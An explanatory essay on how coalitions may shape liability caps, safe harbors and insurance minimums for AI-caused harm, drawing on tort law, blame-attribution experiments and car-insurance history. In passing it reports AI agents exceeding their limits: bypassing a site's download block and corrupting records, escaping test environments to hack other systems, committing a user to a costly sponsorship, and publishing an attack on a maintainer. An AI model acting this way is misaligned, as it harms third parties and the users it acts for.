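# Which Coalitions Will Decide Liability Limits for AI-Caused Harm

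## What a liability limit is and whom it protects

A liability limit is a law that restricts what an injured person can recover in court from whoever caused the injury. It may cap the award, set a deadline for suing, shield defendants who meet certain conditions, or bar a whole class of claims from state courts. American legislatures have passed such limits for employers, doctors and the makers of small aircraft, among others, and now have proposals to do the same for companies that build or use artificial intelligence. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that ordinary injury law is the main legal restraint on advanced AI because so little regulation applies before a system is released. If that is right, a limit on AI lawsuits would weaken that restraint.

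### How an injury claim works

A tort is an act or omission that harms a person or property in a way the courts recognize. The injured person (the plaintiff) sues the alleged injurer (the defendant), usually under state law, much of which judges developed case by case. In *The Economics of U.S. Tort Liability*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office, Beider and Elliott (2003) estimated that about 95 percent of tort suits begin in state courts.

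Many claims rest on negligence, which means liability for failing to take reasonable care. The plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, broke it and so caused an injury. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), defendants typically answer only for injuries they could reasonably have anticipated, as when a delivery driver runs a red light and hits a cyclist. Under strict liability, the defendant must pay for the harm even if they took reasonable care. The best-known example is defective products, where the plaintiff must show that a business sold the product in a defective condition and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the business was careless. One justification is that the seller can often bear or insure the loss more easily than the injured person. Injured bystanders can sue as well as buyers, as the Congressional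 Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014) explains.

The choice between these two rules could decide many AI cases. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne raises the possibility that AI agents (programs that carry out multistep tasks with little supervision) might harm strangers even when everyone takes reasonable care. Under a negligence rule, some of those strangers would then bear the loss themselves, because nobody had been careless.

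A plaintiff who wins collects economic damages for financial losses such as hospital costs and missed wages. Non-economic damages compensate for pain and suffering. Punitive damages are awarded on top of these to punish especially bad conduct. Judges already reduce punitive awards without legislation. In the case of the customer scalded by McDonald's coffee, the trial court cut a $2.7 million punitive award to $480,000, three times the compensation.

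Beider and Elliott report that 97 percent of the tort cases concluded in federal trial courts in fiscal year 2000 ended before a verdict. A limit therefore has much of its effect in settlement talks, because a defendant has no reason to offer more than the most a court could order.

When several defendants share the fault, how much the victim can collect depends partly on whether the state applies joint and several liability, a rule that lets the victim collect the whole award from any one of them. Suppose a jury awards $10 million and finds a bankrupt startup 90 percent at fault and a rich company 10 percent at fault. Under joint and several liability, the rich company pays all $10 million and can try to recover $9 million from the startup, though it will probably fail. Under the alternative, several liability, the rich company pays $1 million and the victim goes without the rest. Many states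 have restricted or abolished joint and several liability, which limits what defendants owe even without a dollar cap.

Insurers pay a large share of tort awards. In return for premiums, a liability insurer defends the policyholder and pays the settlement or judgment up to the policy's maximum. The Economic Report of the President (2004) cites an estimate of $233.4 billion for all spending on the tort system in 2002, including legal defense, payments to the injured and insurers' overhead. The tort system is an expensive way to get money to injured people. By Beider and Elliott's figures, victims who filed claims received 46 cents of each dollar spent directly on the system, and lawyers and insurance expenses took the other 54. By comparison, overhead in state workers' compensation programs was about 20 percent, not counting what workers paid their own lawyers.

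### The devices

A liability cap is a legal maximum on what an injured person, or everyone injured in one event, can recover. Per-person caps often apply only to pain and suffering. The Congressional Budget Office has described a nationwide option for medical malpractice that would limit non-economic damages to $250,000. Such a cap takes a larger share of the award from people who lose little or no income. If a worker who loses $1 million in wages and a retiree who loses none have the same injury, and a jury values the pain of each at $1 million, the worker collects $1.25 million of a $2 million award, while the retiree collects $250,000 of a $1 million award. The defendant saves $750,000 in each case, and the insurer no longer has to guess how much a jury will award for pain.

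A per-event ceiling limits the total compensation for everyone hurt in one accident. It has no effect on small accidents, but when damages exceed the ceiling, what each victim gets depends on how many others were hurt. The ceiling also fixes the most a defendant could owe after a catastrophe, which lets an insurer price a policy it might otherwise refuse to sell.

An insurance minimum is the least liability insurance the law requires a person or company to carry. It is meant to ensure there is money to pay claims, since a judgment against a defendant with no assets is worth very little, but it doesn't limit what victims can claim. The policyholder pays premiums every year even if nothing goes wrong, and the insurer gains customers who are required to buy. A minimum can still act as a ceiling in practice, because if the defendant has no other assets, the victim's lawyer will probably settle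 for what the policy pays.

Legislatures sometimes pair a liability limit with a requirement to cover claims. Workers' compensation, which most states had adopted by 1920, is the classic example. Employers had to buy insurance or show that they could pay claims themselves, and injured workers received scheduled benefits without proving fault. Beider and Elliott note that both workers and employers favored it. Workers had often lost in court or waited a long time for their money, while employers wanted limited, predictable payments.

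A safe harbor protects a defendant that meets stated conditions from some or all lawsuits. For AI agents, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) contrasts ordinary liability, the stick, with immunity, the carrot, for companies that accept measures such as outside audits and public disclosure. The victim of a compliant company loses all or part of a claim, and gets something in exchange only if the conditions prevent injuries. The company spends money on compliance and gains certainty about its liability. The insurer faces fewer claims and can use the audits to set premiums, though some disputes will shift to whether the policyholder met the conditions. Most of a safe harbor's value depends on how its conditions are drafted. Beider and Elliott considered a related idea, immunity for products that a federal agency has certified as safe, and warned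 that firms would then push to broaden federal standards to win exemption for more products.

Time limits bar claims filed too late. The malpractice option would give adults one year from discovering an injury and children three. A harsher version counts from when the product was new. Under the General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994, the maker of a small plane not used in scheduled service is not liable for a crash if the plane is more than 18 years old, so the right to sue can expire before the accident happens. Such limits protect manufacturers and their insurers from claims over old products, while victims of late-appearing harm lose the most.

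Preemption is when federal law overrides state law, including the right to sue under state law. Since most tort law is state law, a broad preemption clause can have the same effect as a liability cap of zero. Congress may override all state law on a subject or only some of it, and may or may not replace what it overrides. Defendants and insurers get one set of rules instead of fifty. What victims get depends on the replacement. For vaccine injuries, for instance, Congress created a federal compensation fund and restricted lawsuits by people who accept its money.

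### A $500 million loss under a $200 million ceiling

Suppose an accident does $500 million of harm and the law caps liability at $200 million per event. If the victims share the money in proportion to their losses, each recovers 40 cents on the dollar, or 30 cents if their lawyers take a quarter of that. The other $300 million of harm remains. Victims bear some of it out of savings and lost income, their own health and property insurers bear some and pass it on to everyone who pays premiums, and public programs cover part of the rest.

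The ceiling also changes what the company will do before an accident. If a $300 million precaution were certain to prevent the accident, it would save society $500 million in harm. But the company would be spending $300 million to avoid a $200 million bill, so on those numbers alone it would have no reason to take the precaution. This is economists' main objection to ceilings. The main counterargument is that juries can award too much, particularly for pain and punishment, and that a company expecting to pay two dollars for each dollar of harm will overspend on precautions or withdraw useful products, including medicines that would have saved lives. Beider and Elliott found the data too limited to say whether the system as a whole deters too much or too little.

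A ceiling reduces what victims receive only if the defendant could pay more than the ceiling. If victims are owed $500 million and the company and its insurer can pay only $150 million, victims get 30 cents on the dollar with or without a $200 million ceiling. They would get more under a law that capped liability at $200 million but required companies to carry that much insurance than under unlimited liability with no insurance requirement.

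Legislatures often write ceilings as fixed dollar amounts, which inflation erodes. At 3 percent a year, prices multiply by about 2.43 over 30 years, so the same accident would cost $1.21 billion while the ceiling would still be $200 million.

| Years after enactment | Cost of the same accident | Ceiling in year-zero dollars | Recovery per dollar lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $500 million | $200 million | 40 cents |
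| 10 | $672 million | $149 million | 30 cents |
| 20 | $903 million | $111 million | 22 cents |
| 30 | $1,214 million | $82 million | 16 cents |

To hold recovery at 40 cents on the dollar, the ceiling would have to rise to about $485 million. A $250,000 ceiling on pain and suffering loses value at the same rate, falling to about $103,000 in original dollars. Defendants therefore gain a little every year without new legislation, while victims need the legislature to raise the ceiling just to keep the same protection. Inflation also erodes an insurance minimum, which hurts both victims and any defendant with savings, because the required policy covers less and less of the award.

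### Who can end up paying when an AI agent does damage

Suppose a café owner subscribes to a bookkeeping service that gives its customers an AI agent, which runs on a model from a large AI company. The owner tells the agent to collect last year's invoices from a coffee wholesaler's website. The site blocks bulk downloads, but the agent gets around the block and corrupts the wholesaler's order records in the process.

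The AI company is the developer, which builds the model. The bookkeeping service is the deployer, the business or professional that puts an AI system to work on customers, patients or staff. The café owner is the user, the person who instructs the system. The wholesaler is the third party, someone harmed by an AI system they neither built nor used.

The wholesaler cannot sue the agent, which can neither pay damages nor appear in court, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit notes in *Agentic AI Part II*. Each of the others can offer a defense. The owner asked only for invoices, the service did not design the model, and the developer had never heard of the wholesaler. PYMNTS reports that vendors and the businesses using their tools are already negotiating contracts over who bears such losses, but those contracts do not bind consumers, and the wholesaler never signed one. California's AB 316, in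 force since January 2026, stops defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm by itself. Courts have generally been reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses, such as missed sales, in negligence cases, so the wholesaler's lawyers would want to show that corrupted records are damaged property.

How liability is split between the user and the developer might depend on what the user knew and authorized. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal paper on tracing fault in AI systems, places most of the blame on the developer when the user is naive, but says a malicious instruction may shift blame to the user while leaving the developer partly responsible. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes that courts read the interaction log to find where the agent departed from its assigned task. An old rule about employees is similar, since an employer is generally not liable for what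 a worker does outside the job. In the café case, much would depend on whether "collect the invoices" covered getting past the block.

Yao's examples also show how easily a user could become either the plaintiff or the defendant in a lawsuit. In one, the user was the victim. He asked an agent to find him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and while he slept it committed him to a sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. In another, an agent wrote and published an attack on a volunteer software maintainer who had rejected its code. Its operator, who had given it wide latitude and did not read the post first, could be the defendant.

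Courts have not settled who pays for harm caused by AI. The closest appellate decision is *Amazon v. Perplexity*, about an AI company whose browser assistant shopped on Amazon for its users. Amazon sued under the federal anti-hacking statute and won an injunction in March 2026. The trial court thought it irrelevant that users had let the assistant into their own accounts, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). On August 4 the federal appeals court for the western states threw the injunction out. It viewed the assistant as a tool and concluded that the users, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) recounts that the judges found "little to no existing caselaw" on responsibility for AI agents and expressly left open whether Perplexity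 could be liable in tort. The court let the ruling stand in September, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and comments on the case alongside McCarthy, asked whether users could be liable if Perplexity is not.

Liability can be unclear even when there is no outside user to blame. In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and broke into other organizations' systems, and Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, found no clear legal answer. When work passes among several companies' agents, even more parties could be liable, and Srinivasan (2026) argues that current legal thinking, with its single chain of developer, deployer and user, has already fallen behind. This uncertainty matters more because the Trump administration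 prefers liability to new safety rules, as Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*.

Ordinary people can therefore appear in an AI case as victims, defendants or customers. Someone who pictures an agent wiping out their own records will want a high limit or none, and a defendant with money. Someone who pictures being the café owner may want protection from a ruinous judgment, and has some reason to worry. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes senators of both parties seeking liability for users as well as makers. A customer may never think about lawsuits, but pays for the developer's insurance through the subscription price and might accept a limit that made the product cheaper. The same person can hold all of these positions at different times. The political question is which position voters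 will have in mind when a legislature takes up a limit, and which organized interests will get to speak for it.

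## How identifying with one party changes judgments of blame

Suppose a newspaper reports that the café owner's bookkeeping agent corrupted the wholesaler's records. One reader runs a small shop and uses similar software, and another keeps the accounts for a food supplier. The shopkeeper probably worries about being sued for something a program did overnight, and the accountant about losing a year of orders. Each identifies with one party, meaning they see themselves in that party and judge the dispute from its position.

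Identification can affect the law only if a reader hears of the harm, sees themselves in someone in the story, decides who was at fault, and then connects that judgment to a law about damages. Many people don't complete all four steps. The shopkeeper might blame the software company but never learn that the legislature is voting on a liability ceiling that month. Psychologists have studied the second and third steps since the 1960s, and more recently they have repeated the work with stories that involve AI systems. Much less evidence connects blame to opinions about liability law.

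### Defensive attribution

In 1966 the psychologist Elaine Walster proposed that people dislike the thought of disaster striking at random, so the worse an accident is, the more they want to hold someone responsible for it. In a 1970 paper on "defensive attribution", Kelly Shaver argued that people are more lenient toward those who resemble them, because they would want the same leniency if they ever caused such an accident. When Jerry Burger combined 22 studies in 1981, he found support for Shaver's link between resemblance and leniency, but only a weak effect of severity.

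If Shaver was right, voters who can picture themselves as the defendant should blame defendants less and be more open to limiting what they owe. Individual studies give the theory mixed support. Hill (1975), in *Attribution of Responsibility in a Campus Stabbing Incident*, found that questionnaire answers about a real crime were compatible with it, but later studies gave it less support. In *An Experimental Study of Defensive-Attribution Theory*, Moroi asked 153 undergraduates to assign responsibility in four traffic accidents. They put more blame on the people who caused the accidents when the outcomes were worse, but personal relevance made no difference. *Perpetrator or victim?*, an experiment on a car crash, tested defensive attribution against two rival theories. Men gave the driver a shorter jail term when the driver had suffered too, and women gave a longer one only when bystanders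 were hurt. Those patterns seem to reflect ideas about fairness more than self-protection.

Arrowood, Younger and Earn (1978), in *Happy Accidents*, suggested a less psychological explanation for Shaver's result, that differences in blame may reflect how likely people think an accident is. Someone who drives on ice every winter knows how easily a careful driver can skid, and so may blame the driver less. In politics the two explanations would often be hard to tell apart, since people who resemble a defendant also tend to know the defendant's job.

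Identifying with a victim can make people blame the victim less or more. According to *Understanding how people rationalize victim-blaming and empathy in sex trafficking*, feeling similar to a victim may bring empathy and less blame, or it may bring fear, which people can relieve by deciding that the victim did something they would never do. So a voter who imagines being the wholesaler might want full compensation, or, if they keep backups themselves, might take comfort in deciding that the wholesaler should have kept them too.

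### Doctors, drivers and the owners of driverless cars

A survey about medical AI comes closer to the politics of liability because one of the groups surveyed, physicians, could be sued. *Public vs physician views of liability for artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) found that 66.0 percent of the US public and 57.3 percent of physicians would hold the physician responsible for an error in care that a doctor and an algorithm delivered together. Physicians were more willing than the public to hold the vendor liable (43.8 percent to 32.9 percent) and somewhat more willing to hold the healthcare organization liable.

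These gaps, about 9 to 11 points for the physician and the vendor, are in the direction that identification predicts. But most physicians still blamed the physician, so sympathy for their own profession did not reverse the majority view. Some of the gap may also come from knowledge, since doctors who have used such software know that the person at the bedside often cannot check its output.

A study of hospital accidents, *Investigators are human too*, gives some reason to suspect that knowledge, rather than identification, makes people more lenient. Members of the public gave the staff involved an average responsibility rating of 3.67, healthcare staff gave 3.39 and clinical experts gave 2.82. Professional solidarity could explain that pattern, but non-clinical experts, who had less reason to identify with the staff, gave the lowest average, 2.66. The two expert groups' averages are imprecise,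 so their order could easily be due to chance, but expertise still went with leniency in both groups.

Cars are a harder test for the theory that people protect those who resemble them. Most American adults drive, so if the theory is right, they should favor a human driver over a machine. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018; journal version 2020) found the opposite in one common kind of crash. Participants read about crashes that killed a pedestrian, in cars where a main driver and a backup driver shared control. The study varied which of the two was human. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver about equally whether it was a human or a machine. When both made mistakes, they blamed the human more.

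Participants blamed the machine less when a human shared control of the car. On a 100-point scale, a fully autonomous car that killed the pedestrian scored 75.6 for blame. In the same crash with a human who should have intervened, the machine scored 59.5 and the human about 70. When the human drove and the machine failed to step in, the machine scored 48.5. Participants rated human and machine as equally competent, so perceived ability does not explain the gap. The gap disappeared in a third study, where the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five.

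Awad and colleagues concluded that juries might not put enough pressure on the makers of shared-control cars, and that federal safety rules might have to. A real jury hears far more about the manufacturer than these participants did. But the basic finding is still bad for the café owner, whose case also involved a person nominally in charge and a machine that made the damaging move, with neither stopping it.

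People blame even occupants who have no control over the car. *Not in Control, but Liable?* (Zhai, Wang and Liu, 2024) reports seven experiments with 2,668 people that compared the owner of a fully automated car, a passenger in a driverless taxi and a passenger in an ordinary taxi. None of the three was driving, and each car caused the same injury to a pedestrian. Participants assigned more responsibility to the occupants of the driverless cars than to the ordinary taxi passenger. They thought these occupants should have foreseen the possible consequences of using such a car, but not that they had more control.

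Participants assigned extra blame for choosing a driverless car whether they took the occupant's point of view or an observer's, though taking the occupant's view might have softened the ratings overall. Owners of AI agents may face the same reaction, since they also chose to hand a task to a machine. The title of *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* suggests that having only partial control doesn't excuse people either.

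### When an AI agent does the damage

With an AI agent, the user may have asked for something harmless and left the method to the software. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested that situation in five studies of British and American participants, all involving stolen money. In the basic story, a user tells an AI system to make money and the system hacks bank accounts. Fifty people rated how much each was to blame from 0 to 100, giving the AI an average of 78 and the user 45.

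In a second study with about 160 people, the user's blame rose to 87 and the AI's fell to 47 when the user ordered the hacking. When the AI chose the goal as well as the method, the scores barely differed from those in the basic story. People seem to care much more about whether the user asked for the harm than about how far the AI went beyond its instructions.

Carro and Lagnado then added the developer, which had either skipped security tests or ignored their results. Participants treated the developer as a major cause even though it was far removed from the theft. Adding the developer lowered the ratings of the human user, most clearly when the user had asked only for money, and left the AI's ratings largely unchanged. Describing the AI as two components, a language model that planned and a tool that acted, also lowered the user's blame, from 50 to 28. Participants rated each party on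 its own scale, so they could blame one more without blaming another less.

So whether the story includes the developer matters a lot for the café owner. A lawyer or campaign seeking sympathy for users has good reason to describe the developer's choices in detail. A developer would do better with a story about one careless person and a machine.

The developer also has a problem that it can't remove from the story so easily, because the law will not let a jury blame the machine. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, studied what people do with that blame. They recruited 199 American mock jurors online, all with at least a bachelor's degree, and gave each two of four cases:

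- a scammer clones a woman's voice from her videos and fakes her kidnapping
- a man with a history of kidney problems follows an AI-written diet that a friend passed on
- an editor puts an author's manuscript into an AI system, which leaks it
- an AI system deletes a business's files after the victim has ignored two emails recommending backups

The jurors first learned simplified legal tests for lack of care, causation and foreseeability. They then divided the fault among the victim, the company deploying the AI, the user and the AI itself. Of the 190 jurors who passed the comprehension checks on both cases, 69 (36 percent) gave the AI some fault in at least one case. Jurors did this much more often in the leaked manuscript and lost data cases (nearly 40 percent) than in the diet case (under 10 percent).

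Nguyen and colleagues next told the jurors that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. In 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, jurors moved some of its share to the victim, the user or both. They would presumably have moved the whole share to the company if they had thought of the AI as the company's employee or product.

The count of 71 overstates the effect, because a juror who removes the AI and scales up everyone else's share of blame in proportion will assign more to the victim and the user without thinking any worse of them. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recounted, including only shifts beyond proportional scaling, and found 26 out of 95. This suggests that about a quarter of these judgments turned against the victim or user in particular.

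Three jurors in the manuscript case show how much these shifts in blame can change an award. Each began by assigning 10 percent of the blame to the author, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. Here is what the author would collect on a $100,000 loss if the award is reduced by the author's own share and each defendant pays only its own.

| Final split: victim / company / user | Victim collects if both defendants pay | Victim collects if the user has no money |
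| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 / 55 / 35 | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| 12 / 47 / 41 | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| 25 / 30 / 45 | $75,000 | $30,000 |

Under joint and several liability, the company would owe the whole amount in the middle column even if the user could not pay. Nguyen and colleagues propose this rule for companies and users who carelessly deploy or use generative AI. The rule would not help a victim whose own share of the fault had grown.

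In the last part of the experiment, some jurors learned a rule under which a small change in fault has a large effect on the award, and a calculator showed them the resulting payments as they entered their percentages. Few used this information to steer money to the victim. Only 10 of 258 judgments crossed the rule's threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. One juror lowered the victim's fault from 50 to 49 percent, just enough to avoid a bar on any recovery, and gave the same reasons as before. Most people seem to decide who was at fault without adjusting their judgment to change the award. A voter could likewise blame a company wholeheartedly without asking how much money a liability limit would let it keep.

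The experiment did not include a developer separate from the deploying company or measure whether jurors identified with the victim or the user. Some victims in its cases also had obvious faults, which makes them easier to blame. Even so, its results fit an older finding by Valerie Hans, whom Nguyen and colleagues cite, that civil jurors held corporations to a higher standard than individuals and were suspicious of injured people.

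### Blaming the machine and charging the company

The evidence suggests that people who blame an AI also tend to blame its maker more. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), participants whose explanations stressed the AI's own agency blamed its developers more, and those who rejected the idea of blaming machines tended to blame developers less. In the study of partially automated cars, people who commented that a vehicle is only a machine assigned less responsibility to both the driver and the manufacturer. These are correlations among people who already held those views, so they do not prove that calling AI a mere tool would protect a company, but they do suggest that blaming the AI is a poor defense with the public.

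Blaming someone is also different from deciding who should pay. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, found in two experiments of 200 people each that participants blamed AI and human agents to a similar degree for the same bail decisions, though an AI can't pay anyone. In *Human Perceptions of AI-Caused Harm* (2025), laypeople expected both users and developers to pay damages, with developers paying the largest share in most cases. National opinion polls ask more broadly whether people want AI companies to be liable at all.

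Frightening people about AI in general does not seem to change whom they blame. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, had 97 of their 815 American participants read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards this group thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less faith in safety testing. But when they ranked the user, the developer and the AI by responsibility for specific harms, the rankings of users and developers barely changed. One reading session is much less exposure than a year of news, so blame could still shift over a longer period. But the result makes it less likely that general public alarm about AI will lead directly to a coalition for developer liability.

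### What a ceiling is worth to one voter

Voters also have a material interest, whatever they feel about the parties. A cap on liability may make products cheaper for them and, if it covers users, protect them from lawsuits, but leave them with less compensation after a serious injury.

In an invented example, a ceiling saves the voter $12 a year on AI products, but each year the voter has a 1 in 100,000 chance of an injury for which the ceiling would cost them $200,000 in compensation. The expected loss is $2 a year, so the voter comes out $10 ahead. If the voter also has a 1 in 200,000 chance each year of owing $100,000 more than the ceiling would allow, the ceiling's protection from lawsuits is worth another 50 cents a year.

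In general, the voter gains from the ceiling if *S + qJ > pL*. Here *S* is the yearly saving, *q* the chance of being sued for more than the ceiling, *J* the amount the ceiling would then spare the voter, *p* the chance of an injury above the ceiling, and *L* the compensation lost. The result depends on numbers that nobody knows well.

| Assumption, leaving out the voter's own lawsuit risk | Saved per year | Cost per year | Net |
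| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The example above | $12.00 | $2.00 | +$10.00 |
| Voter dreads large losses | $12.00 | $4.00 | +$8.00 |
| Prices fall by no more than the lawsuit system saves | $4.35 | $2.00 | +$2.35 |
| Companies pass on a tenth of the saving | $1.20 | $2.00 | −$0.80 |
| Injuries are ten times as likely | $12.00 | $20.00 | −$8.00 |

The $4.00 figure for a voter who dreads large losses assumes that the voter has $250,000 in total wealth and that each halving of wealth hurts equally. Such a voter would pay about $4 a year to avoid the risk of losing $200,000, which is double the plain average but well below $12.

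The $4.35 figure uses Beider and Elliott's rate, at which victims receive 46 cents of each dollar spent on payouts and legal costs, so paying victims $2 less saves about $4.35 in all. For prices to fall by $12, companies would have to save on something else too, such as precautions or insurers' charges for uncertainty. If they cut useful precautions, injuries become more likely and the voter moves toward the bottom row of the table.

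A ceiling could be a reasonable bargain for the average voter or a bad one, but either way the stake is only about ten dollars a year. In a 1991 review, David Sears and Carolyn Funk found that material self-interest usually has little effect on people's policy opinions unless the stake is large and clear, as it is for smokers facing cigarette taxes. The average voter's stake in a ceiling is small and uncertain, so self-interest probably has little effect on most voters' opinions of it.

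### Why small stakes seldom decide laws

In a country of 250 million adults, the invented ceiling would save customers $3 billion a year. It would also cost 2,500 injured people $200,000 each, or $500 million in total. The savings are six times the losses, but no individual customer has much reason to do anything about it.

The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Each member of a large group benefits from a favorable law whether or not they worked for it, so each is tempted to leave the work to others, and a group of millions may never organize. A small group with large individual stakes has less of this problem. If the ceiling also added $300 million a year to the combined profits of five developers, each would have $60 million a year at stake, enough to easily justify hiring lobbyists. Plaintiffs' lawyers would have a stake on the other side,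 since a quarter of the $500 million that victims lose would be $125 million a year in fees.

The 2,500 future victims have the most to lose per person, but they are the least able to organize because they don't yet know who they are. People already injured, and their families, can speak for them. Many of these advocates campaign despite having little financial reason to, since their own claims may predate the ceiling. Olson's theory explains this poorly.

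In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), James Q. Wilson asked whether a law's costs and benefits fall on a few people or are spread over many. If a few benefit and many each bear a small cost, the few often win with little public attention, which Wilson called client politics. If many benefit a little and a few bear a large cost, the law usually needs an "entrepreneur", a politician or activist who uses a scandal or disaster to get the public's attention. If both costs and benefits are concentrated, organized groups fight each other. If both are spread widely, ordinary voters' opinions matter most.

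A cap on AI developers' liability starts out as client politics and becomes a fight between interest groups once plaintiffs' lawyers get involved. A new law making developers pay for harm done by their AI agents would need a policy entrepreneur, and a sympathetic victim would help greatly. A minimum insurance requirement for ordinary users would be closer to Wilson's majoritarian case, because the public would share both the cost and the protection.

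Unlike the $10, identification can therefore make a person care about a law that will probably never affect them. This also gives organized groups a reason to choose carefully whom they feature in a campaign.

### Does organized money explain everything?

A skeptic could say that this psychology has no real effect on liability law, and that whoever spends the most on lobbying gets the law they want. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) provide serious evidence for a version of this view. They compared outcomes on 1,779 US policy questions with the preferences of average citizens, affluent citizens and interest groups. They found that affluent citizens and business groups had substantial independent influence, while average citizens had little or none.

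*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner et al., 2009) followed 98 issues in Washington and found that the resources on each side did little to predict which side won. Rich and poor groups often joined the same coalition, and defending existing law was much easier than changing it. Existing law in most places leaves liability to ordinary lawsuits, so companies that want a limit have to win a vote, while plaintiffs' lawyers only have to block one. A federal bill overriding state law would face the same obstacle.

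The money view also doesn't explain campaign tactics well. If public sympathy were irrelevant, a large company would have no reason to let a family doctor or shop owner make its case. This is only moderate evidence, since campaigns also waste money. Senators of both parties have sought liability for some of the richest companies in the country, but this adds little to the case against the money view because proposing a bill takes little effort.

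Money probably decides which proposals get written and who takes part in writing them, but identification may change what the same money can buy. If so, limits should pass more easily when many voters could be the defendant, and an industry's lobbyists should do better when they share a cause with ordinary people than when those people are the likely victims. If only money matters, public sympathy should make no difference once spending is equal. Aviation is fairly close to a natural experiment, because passengers fought one limit on crash lawsuits and private pilots asked for another.

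## Car insurance minimums, where most voters could be the defendant

If limits on liability pass more easily when voters can picture themselves being sued, car law should show it, because most American adults drive and any of them could cause a crash. Legislatures have seldom set a dollar cap on liability just for careless drivers. They have set insurance minimums instead, and a low minimum often works as a cap because liability insurers make the vast majority of tort payments, according to Abraham and Sharkey's *The Glaring Gap in Tort Theory*.

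### How states came to require cover

Only about a quarter of the 20 million vehicles in the United States were insured, according to *Compulsory Insurance*, a 1926 New Zealand newspaper report archived by Papers Past. The first "financial responsibility" laws required little of drivers until they had hurt someone, so they did nothing for an uninsured driver's first victim. Connecticut tried a limited requirement in 1925. New York followed in 1929 with a law that suspended the license and registration of anyone who committed certain serious driving offenses or failed to pay a judgment after a serious accident. To get them back, the driver had to prove that he could pay in future, according to the Actuarial Review.

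Massachusetts went further and made insurance compulsory. State officials had recommended this in 1920, but the legislature did not act. A later commission proposed giving the victim a claim on the car itself, and that bill failed too. Under a law passed in 1925, nobody could register a car from January 1927 without cover of $5,000 for injury to one person and $10,000 for one accident. Blanchard's *Compulsory Motor Vehicle Liability Insurance in Massachusetts* (1936) mentions two petitions to put the law to a popular vote. The sponsors withdrew one, and the other did not meet the legal requirements, so there is no vote count to show what drivers thought.

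The American Automobile Association, a motorists' group, opposed compulsory insurance. It argued that the requirement would breed recklessness and that it was unfair to make every motorist pay because a minority could not cover the damage they did. Blanchard found no sign of recklessness and concluded that the Massachusetts law had neither raised nor lowered fatal accidents. Measured against gasoline sales, the death rate fell 32 percent in Massachusetts between 1926 and 1935 and 25 percent in the other New England states. The complaint about fairness lasted longer because it came from people looking at their own premiums.

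A Georgia State University witness who spoke against compulsory cover told the Alaska Legislature that insurers do not welcome laws forcing everyone to buy their product, though most people assume they do. The Massachusetts experience explains why. The state's insurance commissioner set the premiums for the required cover, and drivers, unlike insurance companies, could vote. Each year the commissioner chose rates below those the industry's bureau recommended. From 1927 to 1935 the insurers' losses exceeded the allowance for losses in the premiums by $16.2 million, or 13 percent. Politicians came to the annual hearings to protest on behalf of their constituents. One commissioner, Wesley Monk, resigned rather than give the governor lower rates than he thought correct.

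In *The Case Against Compulsory Automobile Insurance* (1954), McVay, the president of an Ohio insurance group, said the industry opposed the compulsory system. He complained that Massachusetts had turned car insurance into a "political football" and that insurers there were paying out $1.84 for each dollar of premium on the bad drivers the state assigned to them. He also feared that compulsion would lead to state-run insurance.

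The industry had an alternative. By then 44 states had a stronger kind of financial responsibility law, under which an uninsured driver who had been in an accident had to deposit money to cover the damage or lose his license. In *The New York Motor Vehicle Safety Responsibility Act*, Jones considered New York's version, which took effect in 1942, the nearest thing to compulsory insurance since the Massachusetts law. McVay reported that the insured share of New York's cars had risen under it from about 30 percent to more than 96 percent. If those figures are right, making insurance compulsory could have raised that share by less than four percentage points.

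The governor's administration in New York pressed for compulsory insurance anyway, and the state adopted it in 1956, nearly thirty years after the Massachusetts law took effect. North Carolina followed in 1957, according to a history in the Alaska Legislature's files. FEE, a free-market group critical of the New York law, pointed out that it also made drivers cover passengers, property damage and accidents in other states, all of which Massachusetts drivers could decline. The insurers had lost the fight over compulsory cover, at least in New York. The amount of cover required remained small, and the fight over it was much quieter.

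### California's $15,000 minimum, 1967 to 2025

In 1967 California set its minimum cover at $15,000 for injury to one person, $30,000 for everyone injured in an accident, and $5,000 for damaged property, which insurers write as 15/30/5. These limits did not change until 2025. The California Senate Committee on Insurance's analysis *SB 1107* (2022) reports that it took about $130,700 in March 2022 to buy what $15,000 had bought in March 1967. By that measure, inflation had cut the value of the required cover by 89 percent without any vote to reduce it. The bill's sponsors compared the property minimum with the price of a Ford Mustang, which was $2,200 in 1967, so $5,000 would have replaced two. In 2022 a new Mustang started at $27,205.

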